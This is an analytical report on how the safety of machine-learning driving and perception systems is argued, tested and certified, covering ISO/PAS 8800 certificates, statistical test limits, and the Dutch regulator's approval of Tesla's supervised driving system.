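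*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to include one of these doubts in the calculation. In its example, a network may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs in Germany, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 representative test images, they can accept up to 148 misses.

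However, some cars will cross into France, and Germany might change the design of its signs. Nobody has tested the network in those conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it fails there every time. If one image in 2,000 comes from outside the intended conditions, these failures use up a quarter of the allowance. The developers must then show a miss rate of about 0.15% in Germany, and the number of misses they can accept falls to roughly 105. The one-in-2,000 figure has to come partly from expert judgement, so the result is less precise than it looks. Still, including the problem in the calculation is better than mentioning it only in a footnote.

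### Robustness tests and formal verification

In robustness tests, engineers add noise or blur to an image and check that the output stays the same. These tests support a claim only about the disturbances the engineers chose. Tests that use artificial rain can mislead if real rain looks different.

Burton and colleagues examined a formal method that exhaustively searches a region around a chosen image for a disturbance that changes the network's answer. They accept that the analysis is sound within that region, but the result depends heavily on which images the engineers choose. It is also unclear how the size of the region relates to the network's performance on the road. For example, a proof about a thousand images of pedestrians in sunshine could make a safety case look strong even though it covers no pedestrians in fog.

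### Explanations that reveal a weakness

Explanations of a network's output are better for exposing problems than for proving safety. Burton and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector on street photographs and examined its feature maps, which are internal grids that show where the network has found a learned pattern. They picked ten that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. These were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians, but for only 5% to 25% when the researchers covered the lower half of each person.

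A parked car or a pushchair can hide someone's legs in the same way. Counting hits and misses on an ordinary test set does not show that the network relies on legs, and the set may contain too few people with hidden legs for the weakness to affect the score. The experiment gives an assessor a good reason to ask for more test images of people standing behind things. However, it does not show that the detector missed more people, and the researchers had selected those ten maps because they responded to legs.

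### Confidence scores

A network's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its detections are correct. Of 1,000 detections with 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. Good calibration supports a safety argument because the car can slow down or use another sensor when confidence is low. Kläs and colleagues count an overlooked stop sign as a safety violation only if the component gives no warning. By that definition, a network that overlooks 1% of stop signs meets a 0.2% limit on violations if it gives a warning for four out of five of the signs it overlooks.

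Calibration is also an average. Suppose half of those 1,000 detections are in dry weather, where 99% are correct, and half are in rain, where 81% are. The network still gets 900 right, so it appears perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident in the rain. Developers therefore have to check calibration separately for each important condition.

### Porsche's tyre-noise classifier

Developers can make the argument easier by choosing a simpler task and model. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe a project by the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Porsche. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and a trained model classifies the road as dry or not dry. The car then adjusts its chassis control, for example through the suspension or spoiler.

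In earlier versions, the chassis control limited how much the classifier could influence the car, so ordinary quality management was enough. Porsche considered relaxing those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. This created an ASIL B requirement that the classifier not report a dry road when it isn't dry.

According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), the model was a form of learning vector quantization. It stores typical examples, or prototypes, for each class and assigns a new sound to the class of the nearest prototype. Experts could examine the prototypes and confirm that they had the known properties of dry and wet roads, but nobody can review SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters in this way.

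The method also makes it easy to see how much noise the classifier can tolerate. If a sound is at distance 3 from the nearest "dry" prototype and distance 7 from the nearest "not dry" one, a disturbance of size δ can change each distance by at most δ. The answer stays the same as long as

3 + δ < 7 − δ

so any disturbance smaller than 2 is harmless. For a deep network, engineers need a special solver to get a comparable result for even one image.

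The task also helped, because wrongly reporting a wet road only makes the car too cautious. The software can therefore output "not dry" whenever its predictions conflict. SMIRK has no such safe default, because both braking and not braking can kill someone.

Even so, the team found far too many combinations to test when it listed the properties of tyres, road surfaces and the air between them that might affect the sound. Experts then reduced the list. For example, they tested only the smallest and largest tyres, because they saw no sign that tyre size interacted with other properties. The team used field tests partly to check this judgement, and revised its list when it found anomalies that the listed properties could not explain.

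Burton and colleagues consider the argument convincing, but they helped to write it. The approach uses a few stored sounds, which can represent a dry road reasonably well, but it would be hard to transfer to pedestrian detection because a few stored images cannot represent every pedestrian.

### When a good structure hides weak evidence

A safety case can document every claim and still be wrong. SMIRK's has all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes, yet the system appears to miss the construction worker more often than the limit allows. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing another project's argument can be dangerous if it does not fit. A ready-made diagram makes this mistake easier, because a developer under pressure may concentrate on filling it in.

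One remedy is to write a second argument about how much confidence to place in the first. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes this approach, which separates three kinds of doubt: the stated context may be wrong, the evidence may be invalid, or the conclusion may not follow from the evidence. For each, the developers have to give their reasons for confidence, identify the remaining doubts and explain why these are tolerable.

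For SMIRK, this would have meant asking whether an average miss rate of 3.2% supports the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. It does not, because the system could miss one figure far more often than the others and still have that average. Asking the question would have given a reason to calculate the miss rate for the worker.

Some researchers also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into a score for the whole argument. The same paper points out that these scores depend on subjective judgement. A precise score such as 97% may therefore reflect only the developers' optimism.

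The second argument has a similar weakness if the same team writes both. Developers can reduce it by searching for evidence against their own claims, as Burton and colleagues did with the hidden legs. Assessors can reduce it further by asking for enough detail to recalculate the results. Both problems in SMIRK's results are visible only because its developers published their requirements and detailed counts, which few companies do.

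UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, also requires a safety case and independent assessment. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes, which developers have to consider, make it harder to leave out an awkward topic. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it sets no maximum crash rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the product is in use. For a system like SMIRK, one indicator could be how often the check for unfamiliar images rejects someone whom the radar and later camera images show to be a pedestrian.

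## What certification bodies have accepted since 2025

Certification companies issued the first certificates under ISO/PAS 8800 within five months of its publication in December 2024. Several car makers and suppliers now hold one, but how much it proves depends on what the certification body examined. SMIRK's developers, for example, could have asked for any of these:

- A process certificate would confirm that the company has suitable procedures, such as rules for checking training images and investigating missed pedestrians. The auditor would not have to run the detector.
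- A product certificate would confirm that one specific item, such as a version of the braking code, meets stated requirements.
- A certificate for the trained network's behaviour would identify one set of weights and state how often it may miss a pedestrian and in what conditions. For SMIRK, that might be 7% within 50 metres on rural roads in daylight.

SGS (2025) offers process and product certification, and also certifies people, which shows only what an engineer has learned.

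A process certificate can be entirely correct and still be weak evidence about a network. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS in full but overlooked the problem with the construction worker.

### Certificates for development processes

MUNIK (2025), an automotive safety technology firm, announced on 30 April 2025 that the German testing company DEKRA had given it the world's first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate. The certificate covers MUNIK's development process for AI safety.

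Geely Auto, a large Chinese car maker, announced its own certificate on 24 June. In August, SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) called this the world's first certification for "AI safety process compliance". On the same day, SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) described Geely as the first car manufacturer with such a certificate. If DEKRA certified MUNIK's process in April, Geely's certificate was not the world's first, but Geely could still be the first certified car maker because MUNIK does not make cars.

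The reports also differ on who certified Geely. SGS says it was its joint company, SGS-TÜV Saar, while MarkLines' *Geely becomes first global automaker to achieve ISO/PAS 8800 certification* credits DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. DAkkS checks the competence of organisations that issue certificates, so MarkLines probably confused the accreditor with the certifier.

SGS-TÜV Saar audited Geely several times during the project and found that its "newly established safety process architecture", the way Geely organises its safety work, met all the requirements. Because the process was new, the auditors could have seen little evidence of whether it leads to safer cars.

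TÜV Rheinland issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate in August 2026, to the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a state-owned Chinese car group. The certificate covers the centre's management processes, although TÜV Rheinland (2026) notes that data sets, models, training and behaviour in operation can all affect safety. It adds that evidence structured according to ISO/PAS 8800 may be relevant to type approval. An approval authority would still have to judge the vehicle itself.

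Publicity can greatly overstate what these certificates show. The car brand OMODA & JAECOO obtained one under ISO/PAS 8800 and another under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, after assessments by UL Solutions and TÜV SÜD. Gazzetta.gr's *Η OMODA & JAECOO αποκτά δύο κορυφαίες διεθνείς πιστοποιήσεις Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* calls them an official "AI safety licence" and claims they guarantee that driver assistance, voice interaction and large language models in the cars are fully verified. But it also says the ISO/PAS 8800 certificate is for a development framework, which cannot guarantee that those systems are fully verified.

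Mobileye has a process certificate for a function much like SMIRK's. On 22 October 2026, it received TÜV SÜD's first certificate for the development of automatic emergency braking, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026). TÜV SÜD confirmed that Mobileye's development process complies with ISO 21448, including how it handles the limits of sensors and perception software. Gasgoo reports no limit on how often Mobileye's detector may miss a pedestrian. TÜV SÜD's earlier recommendation of Mobileye's safety management system for driverless cars also concerned process, since Mobileye describes it as an assessment of its "safety governance approach".

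Certificates like these are older than ISO/PAS 8800. In February 2022, StradVision, a company that makes AI-based camera software for cars, announced that TÜV Rheinland had certified it under ISO 26262 (StradVision, 2022). That certificate covered the development and management process behind its trained perception software. Since 2025, certification bodies have been able to check such a process against requirements written for AI, including requirements for its data.

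### Synopsys's encryption block

The first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate for a semiconductor product came in March 2026, according to SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026). It covers a design block from Synopsys that chip makers can build into their own chips. In May, Synopsys made the broader claim that it had the first product certificate of any kind under the standard, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026).

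The block implements MACsec, which protects data travelling over a car's Ethernet network. The sender encrypts each packet and uses a secret key to calculate a short check code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the packet if the codes differ. If someone alters a camera image on its way to the pedestrian detector, the altered packets fail this check. The block is not a neural network and does not learn from examples.

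If a fault delayed the camera images by a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 1.4 metres before the detector received them. Synopsys therefore emphasises predictable timing as well as security. It supplies the block with a safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report, so a chip maker can examine the reasoning behind the certificate.

However, the assessors did not have to solve the main problem with neural networks, which is that nobody can write down the correct output of a pedestrian detector for every input. An engineer can do this for an encryption circuit, for every packet and key. Embedded Computing Design presents ISO/PAS 8800 as a standard for "verified product behavior", but here SGS-TÜV Saar verified the behaviour of a fully specifiable circuit. A car maker that uses the block cannot tell from the certificate how many pedestrians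 its own network will miss.

### No clear certificate for a trained network

No certification body appears to have announced a certificate that clearly covers the behaviour of a trained driving or perception network. Certificates announced only in Chinese, Korean or Japanese may include exceptions. In its Synopsys announcement, SGS claims that companies had previously applied ISO/PAS 8800 mostly to complete AI systems or models, but it names no examples. The certificate SGS issued to Geely covers a process.

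Helm.ai, an American company, makes a perception system that learns from recordings of real driving. According to *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*, UL Solutions certified that components of this system meet ISO 26262 requirements at ASIL B(D), so they can carry one half of a split ASIL D requirement. The components are "safety elements out of context", which a supplier develops without a particular car in mind. The supplier records its assumptions in a safety manual, and the car maker has to check that they hold in its own vehicle.

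Helm.ai does not name the certified components. They might include a trained network, or only the ordinary code that runs the network and checks its output. The certificate applies to "Level 2+" systems, where the driver must keep supervising. Helm.ai also sells the product for Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions, but the certificate does not cover that use. Even if the certificate covers the network, ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, so an assessor could not infer from the certificate how often a fault-free network misses a pedestrian.

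Other high grades belong to conventional software. For example, NVIDIA reports ASIL D for DriveOS 6.0, which is an operating system.

A certificate for behaviour would need a pass mark, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not provide. Chinese and American experts are jointly leading work on a new international standard that may supply one, with quantitative indicators for AI safety in cars (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said that an automated driving system may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that developers would have to divide this allowance among the AI subsystems.

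A developer could test this limit of one failure per 10,000 hours before release. The zero-failure calculation requires 30,000 hours without a failure for 95% confidence, or 300 hours for each of a hundred cars. If the limit is divided equally among ten subsystems, each may fail once in 100,000 hours, and showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure. But a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year could have 40,000 failures annually and still meet the overall limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as a failure, which Li did not define.

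### TÜV SÜD and QuantPi

In October 2026, TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, a German company that tests AI models. QuantPi's platform measures how a model behaves and attaches confidence limits to the results. If a detector misses 20 pedestrians in 10,000 representative encounters, an ordinary benchmark would give a miss rate of 0.2%. With a confidence limit, the tester can also state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.29%. TÜV SÜD plans to use such results as evidence when it assesses AI systems.

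QuantPi does not need access to the model's internal parameters or its training data, so a supplier can keep both secret and the assessor can apply the same method to very different models. But this limits what the assessor can find out. With SMIRK, such a test could have revealed that the system often misses the construction worker, provided that the sample included enough people in work clothes, but not the probable cause, which lay in the training images. TÜV Rheinland insists that data sets and training also matter, which is a reason to treat QuantPi's results as one part of an assessment.

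The partnership does not give QuantPi's tests any official status for cars. QuantPi's chief executive, Philipp Adamidis, refers to formal recognition by a "notified body" for machinery, which is an organisation that an EU country designates to assess products under the Machinery Regulation. Cars need type approval under different legislation. A car maker could include QuantPi's results in its evidence, but a machinery body's acceptance of them would not oblige the approval authority to accept them too.

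TÜV SÜD says the partners will focus first on robots and other regulated industrial uses. Benedikt Pulver, its head of machine safety, describes a path towards "future certification". The company names no product that it has certified on this basis and gives no sample sizes or permitted failure rates. QuantPi's quality management is "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, which is a weaker claim than being accredited under it.

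A major certification body has publicly endorsed statistical tests of a trained model as evidence, despite engineers' low opinion of such methods in the 2017 survey. TÜV SÜD is also developing ratings for AI in cars, and in July it announced one such scheme with the Chinese vehicle research institute CAERI (*TÜV南德与中国汽研联合发布A-Trust 全域车用AI可信能力等级测评体系*, 2026).

### Who pays the certification bodies

Certification bodies earn their fees from the companies they assess, and several sell other services related to the same standard. DEKRA advertises training, TÜV Rheinland offers workshops as well as audits, and UL Solutions offers training and consulting.

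| Certification body | Holder of an ISO/PAS 8800 certificate | Related services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEKRA | MUNIK | Training courses, with certificates for engineers |
| SGS-TÜV Saar | Geely, Synopsys | Safety consulting and training |
| TÜV Rheinland | Dongfeng's research centre | A two-day workshop and product assessments |
| UL Solutions | OMODA & JAECOO, which TÜV SÜD also assessed | Training and consulting |

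A certification body that refuses certificates too often may lose customers to a competitor. This pressure can influence a verdict because the standard's requirements "are not always clearly defined", as TÜV Rheinland tells potential customers. Two bodies could judge the same process differently, and a company could choose the one it expects to be more lenient. The company and the certification body also both have a reason to finish quickly, because claiming to be first is good publicity.

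SGS has several interests in the standard. Its experts helped write ISO/PAS 8800, and SGS-TÜV Saar now certifies companies against it and sells safety consulting. In the same announcement, SGS calls Geely a "key partner" and describes the audit team as independent, but does not say whether Geely also bought consulting. On the other hand, people who helped write a standard should understand it well, and SGS-TÜV Saar has issued more than 800 certificates under ISO 26262 and related standards, all of which could lose value after one scandal. None of this shows that Geely's certificate was undeserved, but an assessor who receives it as evidence has good reason to ask for the full audit report.

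NVIDIA's inspection laboratory has a more direct interest because it inspects the use of NVIDIA's own products. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classifies it as a "Type C (second party) body", so it is not accredited as an independent third party. Its accredited method for ISO/PAS 8800 is documentation review. NVIDIA calls its assessments impartial and offers the reports as supporting evidence for later certification or type approval. The reports could save an outside assessor some work on integration, but they cannot replace that assessor's judgement. TÜV SÜD and QuantPi belong to the laboratory's partner network, and TÜV SÜD has also certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process.

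### Reluctance or lack of demand

In presentation slides, the safety engineering company Critical Systems Labs contrasts the risk-averse mindset of traditional safety assurance with the "move fast and break things" culture of AI. The company may be right about the two cultures, but certification bodies have been quick to sell services for AI in cars, though much slower to vouch for how a trained network behaves.

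Certification bodies earn money from certificates, so they would have a reason to certify a neural network if they thought they could defend the result. TÜV Rheinland already advertises product assessments under ISO/PAS 8800. The lack of any clear example of a certified network may therefore mean that certification bodies do not trust the available evidence.

Customers may also have little use for a certificate of a network's behaviour. A process certificate can remain valid when a company retrains its network, but a behaviour certificate would apply to one set of weights and might be out of date after the next update. Developers might also not want to publish a permitted miss rate for pedestrians, however low. To distinguish certification bodies' reluctance from lack of demand, researchers would need to know how often developers have requested such a certificate and what answer they received,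 but neither side has much reason to publicise a refusal.

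## How the Dutch authority assessed Tesla's driving system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the first such approval in Europe. The system steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets, and relies heavily on trained neural networks. Certification companies can avoid vouching for how a trained network behaves, but an authority that receives an application for type approval has to decide whether to grant it.

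Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The name is more accurate because RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. Drivers who keep ignoring warnings are temporarily unable to switch the system on.

### An exemption from UN Regulation 171

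UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control the car's speed while the driver supervises. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, explains in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that Tesla's system goes beyond both the current rules and the next set of amendments. It does so by combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, in cities and on rural roads.

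RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology that does not fit the harmonised rules. The manufacturer has to show that its product is at least as safe as those rules would make it. The procedure has several steps:

1. One country's authority examines the system and grants a provisional approval, which is valid only in that country.
2. Other member states may recognise the approval on their own territory.
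3. The authority asks the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU.
4. The member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. A yes needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
5. After a yes, the Commission authorises the approval and, according to ETSC, must also bring Regulation 171 into line with it. After a no, the Dutch approval lapses within six months and the national approvals based on it end too, as the Danish road authority explained in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026).

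Ford used the same exemption for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways. City streets are harder, because they have pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

The UN rules are stricter for cars that drive without supervision. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. Such a car must handle emergencies without help, give the driver enough time to take over, and stop by itself if the driver does not respond. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for driverless systems, based on a safety case, and planned to adopt it in mid-2026. Tesla's system does not have to meet these requirements, because the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes.

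### What RDW says it did

RDW gave its fullest account in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which it published after members of the Dutch parliament questioned the approval in June 2026. The assessment took more than 18 months. RDW reports more than 3,000 hours of testing on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system.

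Those kilometres cannot all come from the 3,000 hours, since a single car would have had to average 600 km/h. Most of them presumably come from Tesla's test vehicles. RDW says it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

RDW compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that lacked the system but met European safety rules. This was a sensible choice because the EU already requires features such as automatic emergency braking, so a difference between the two groups could show what the new system adds, provided that similar people drove both. RDW has not published the size of the difference or the events it counted.

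RDW's conclusion also became more cautious. In April, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe". Both times it gave continuous monitoring of the driver as the reason. The June wording is closer to what Article 39 requires.

The public account mostly describes tests and driving data. It does not mention how Tesla chose its training images, what requirements the networks had to meet or how they work internally. RDW may have examined these topics in confidence, but outsiders cannot tell how much design-level assurance supported the approval.

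RDW has continued to assess the system since approving it. The rules require the manufacturer to report yearly, but for now RDW requires monthly reports, and it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

### How much the kilometres can prove

If nobody died during the 1.8 million kilometres, the zero-failure calculation rules out a death rate above one per 600,000 kilometres at 95% confidence. The official American rate for 2013 is about one per 148 million kilometres, so the bound is about 250 times too weak to show that the system is as safe as an average American driver. At that American rate, drivers would cover 1.8 million kilometres without a death about 99% of the time.

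| Distance without a death | Death rate it rules out at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1.8 million km, before approval | More than one per 600,000 km |
| 24 million km, Dutch roads by mid-June | More than one per 8 million km |
| 440 million km | More than one per 148 million km |

With the German motorway rate that Wachenfeld and Winner used, the distance in the last row would be more than four times as long.

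The Dutch driving data are more informative about ordinary collisions. Tesla said, according to Reuters, that its cars had driven 23.6 million kilometres with the system between 10 April and 5 June and had three collisions, none on motorways. (Reuters also quoted the Dutch transport minister as giving the distance as 24 million miles, but RDW's figure is in kilometres and agrees with Tesla's.) Average American drivers would have had about 28 crashes over that distance, at the crash rate Feng and colleagues used. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

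Other explanations are possible, though. Tesla did not say what it counts as a collision, and RDW could not immediately confirm the count. The cars were recent models on Dutch roads in spring, with a person supervising. RDW has not explained what makes an incident "relevant", so it may have known about the three collisions and judged them irrelevant, or it may not have known about them. Even if the count is right, it measures the car and driver together. If the network misses a cyclist and the driver brakes in time, there is no collision for Tesla to count.

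### Tesla's European study

Tesla sent regulators its own study of the system's safety. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the study's methods for a Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). All concluded that the study contains no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

They first criticised the sample size. Tesla had hundreds of millions of miles from manually driven cars in Europe, but only tens or hundreds of thousands from cars using the system, which was too little to compare crash rates. RDW's 1.8 million kilometres are about 1.1 million miles, so RDW apparently had more data than the study used, though still far too little to draw conclusions about deaths.

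The drivers were also different. Tesla's professional engineering drivers used the system, while ordinary owners drove the comparison cars. Suppose professionals brake hard half as often as owners in any car. The study would then show a 50% improvement even if the system did nothing. Tesla could have avoided this by having the same people drive similar routes with and without the system.

Crashes were too rare to compare, so Tesla counted more frequent events as surrogate measures of crash risk: hard braking, rapid acceleration, hard cornering, automatic emergency braking, honking and infrequent use of the indicators. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger. They thought hard braking could be a better one, but its relation to crash rates is not well established.

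That relation matters because a surrogate gives a crash rate only after multiplication:

crashes per km = hard-braking events per km × crashes per hard-braking event

Suppose that owners brake hard once every 100 km and have one crash for every 50,000 such events, or one every 5 million km. If the system halves hard braking and the number of crashes per hard-braking event stays the same, crashes also halve. But that ratio could easily change, because a network may brake hard less often either by leaving larger gaps in traffic or by failing to detect pedestrians. If the ratio doubles, the system no longer reduces crashes.

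A larger sample would not solve this. At one event every 100 km, 1.8 million kilometres contain 18,000 events, enough to measure the braking rate to within about 1.5%. The crash rate would still depend on a factor that nobody had measured. Tesla has not sought outside peer review of the data or the method.

### Whether RDW relied on Tesla's figures

Tesla also gave regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden more general statistics it had published. Independent researchers said these amounted to misleading marketing, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Company leaders had cited such statistics as proof that the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers.

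Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister responsible, answered questions about this in parliament the next day. He accepted that people could question Tesla's statistics but said the approval was based on RDW's "independently verified testing", not on those statistics. RDW told Reuters that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla.

RDW makes a weaker claim in its own explanation. It refers to "the Tesla data used by the RDW" and says only that the assessment did not depend *solely* on the manufacturer's information. The accounts are consistent if RDW ignored the publicity figures but used Tesla's European driving records after checking how the company collected them. In that case, the approval depended partly on Tesla's data and on how thoroughly RDW checked them.

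Emails obtained by Reuters raise doubts about how freely RDW could carry out its review. Tesla pressed the authority to scale back the review and objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work, as Lambert reported in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026). UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands* adds that Tesla threatened to withhold payment until it received an hourly account for every employee involved. A week after the complaint, someone at RDW invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort.

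Other exchanges concerned the tests themselves:

- Tesla wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an RDW inspector present. RDW proposed to follow part of the testing remotely.
- Tesla demanded advance notice of specific tests and the names of the safety drivers. RDW agreed.
- Tesla objected to a meeting about over-the-air software updates. An RDW representative replied that the authority did not want to go too deeply into technical details and did not question the quality of the update process.

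Arguing over an invoice is normal business, and RDW still spent thousands of hours on the system. The concessions on testing are more worrying, because a company that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them. A good result is then weaker evidence of how the system handles unannounced situations. The reply about updates is also worrying, because retraining can invalidate earlier evidence. However, RDW has since approved at least two sets of changes, so it does not let Tesla change the system without review.

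Five experts on regulating automated vehicles read the exchanges for Reuters and had concerns about RDW's impartiality, partly because its staff wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives with Tesla. RDW did not comment on the emails, but said that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently and that contact with them is routine.

RDW could answer much of this criticism by publishing its results, but it has not done so, citing Tesla's trade secrets. The law does protect manufacturers' sensitive information, but a table of kilometres by road type, weather and country, with the number of incidents and a definition of "incident", would reveal little about Tesla's software. Without such a table, outsiders cannot recalculate RDW's results as they could with SMIRK. This matters beyond the Netherlands because, as Claims Journal notes, regulators elsewhere rely heavily on the Dutch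 work. If ten countries accept the same unpublished tests, their approvals should not be counted as ten separate assessments.

### ETSC's questions

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). The table compares seven of them with RDW's two public explanations. RDW may have told ETSC more in private.

| ETSC's question | RDW's public explanations |
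| --- | --- |
| What benefit does the system add to compulsory crash-avoidance features? | A comparison with recent Teslas that lack it, without figures |
| How does hands-off driving affect reaction times? | No figures |
| Did RDW test in other EU countries? | 1.8 million km "in Europe", with no list of countries |
| How does RDW monitor safety after approval? | Monthly reports, with continuous collection and analysis of data |
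| Did RDW consider the American investigations? | American and European software versions are not comparable |
| Did RDW test the system at night? | Night is not mentioned |
| How did RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | Driver monitoring, but no study of prolonged use |

ETSC doubts that there is a safety benefit. It cites research by an American insurance institute that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Jennifer Homendy, who heads the US accident investigation board, described such systems in March 2026 as mainly convenience features. Her board had just investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. RDW's claim of a "positive contribution to road safety" therefore needs published evidence, although none of this shows that Tesla's European system is dangerous.

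The US road safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's system fails to detect degraded camera images or warn the driver about them, and whether it breaks traffic laws, for example by running red lights. RDW rightly says that the European software is different, but that also means American crash statistics provide little support for the European version. RDW could have settled the matter more directly by reporting whether it had tested for these faults.

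### Objections to how the car drives

Some regulators objected to what the system does, regardless of how good the evidence was. In emails, regulators from Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway raised concerns about speeding, icy roads and driver distraction, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘FSD’ faces EU regulator skepticism over speeding, safety concerns*.

Tesla designed the system so that it can exceed the legal speed limit by a margin the driver chooses, using a setting called Speed Offset. On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee that it should vote against the system unless Tesla removed this ability. More test kilometres could not have resolved that objection, because the system was working as intended.

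Tesla reduced the maximum margin from 50% to 10% in November, with RDW's approval, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old margin allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55. Under full braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 27 metres to stop from 75 km/h, 15 metres from 55 and 12 metres from 50. But the car can still exceed the legal limit, so the change does not fully meet Sweden's demand.

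The margin also depends on the car reading the speed limit correctly. A Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a September headline in Claims Journal. If the car reads a 50 km/h limit as 80 km/h, a 10% margin allows it to drive at 88 km/h. This objection concerns both behaviour and evidence, because the size of the risk depends on how often such errors happen.

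The objection about icy roads has more to do with missing evidence. RDW says it tested in extreme weather but does not mention ice, and the 24 million Dutch kilometres were driven from April to June. A Finnish or Swedish official therefore has no public figures for the conditions on their roads in January. Tests on ice could answer the objection, and so could barring the system from operating on icy roads.

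ETSC made the same distinction in a letter to ministers in June. It argued that RDW had published no evidence of a benefit, and separately that American investigators and videos from Dutch roads had shown behaviour that creates new risks. One such video appears to show a Tesla crossing a solid white line to change lanes. A few videos are enough to show that a fault exists, though not how often it occurs.

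### What the supervising driver adds

Several authorities answered the objection to speeding by pointing to the driver. A Danish spokesperson told reporters that drivers have full responsibility, including for speed limits, and an Estonian official gave the driver's ultimate responsibility as the reason for allowing the system. That decides who is to blame after a crash. It lowers the risk only if drivers actually notice the system's mistakes and correct them in time:

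crashes per km = dangerous errors per km × probability that the driver fails to correct one

A reliable driver would greatly reduce the test distance needed to show that the network is safe enough. Suppose the aim is no more than one death per 148 million kilometres, and drivers fail to correct one in 50 of the errors that would otherwise kill someone. The network could then make one such error every 3 million kilometres and still meet the aim. Showing that it does no worse than this takes about 9 million kilometres without such an error, compared with 440 million for a car that nobody supervises. A company could cover 9 million kilometres before release, though that is five times what RDW had.

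But the two factors affect each other. ETSC cites years of research showing that people supervise a system less well the more capable it appears, because their attention drifts when nothing goes wrong. The invented figures below illustrate how much this can matter.

| Network and driver | Dangerous errors | Errors the driver fails to correct | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor network, alert driver | One per 1,000 km | 1 in 1,000 | One per million km |
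| Good network, less attentive driver | One per 100,000 km | 1 in 50 | One per 5 million km |
| Good network, inattentive driver | One per 100,000 km | 1 in 5 | One per 500,000 km |

The good network makes one hundredth as many errors as the poor one, but crashes fall only to a fifth if the driver becomes less attentive. If the driver is inattentive, the car with the good network crashes twice as often as it did with the poor one.

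A better network also makes the driver harder to test. Over 1.8 million kilometres, the poor network would make about 1,800 dangerous errors, and the good one only 18. If the drivers corrected all 18, a tester could rule out only a miss rate above about 15%. Showing that drivers miss no more than one error in 50 would take about 150 errors, all corrected, and the good network would make that many in about 15 million kilometres. The drivers would also have to be ordinary owners who had used the system long enough to trust it. Professional test drivers are paid to expect mistakes, so their corrections are weak evidence of how an owner would respond on a routine drive home from work.

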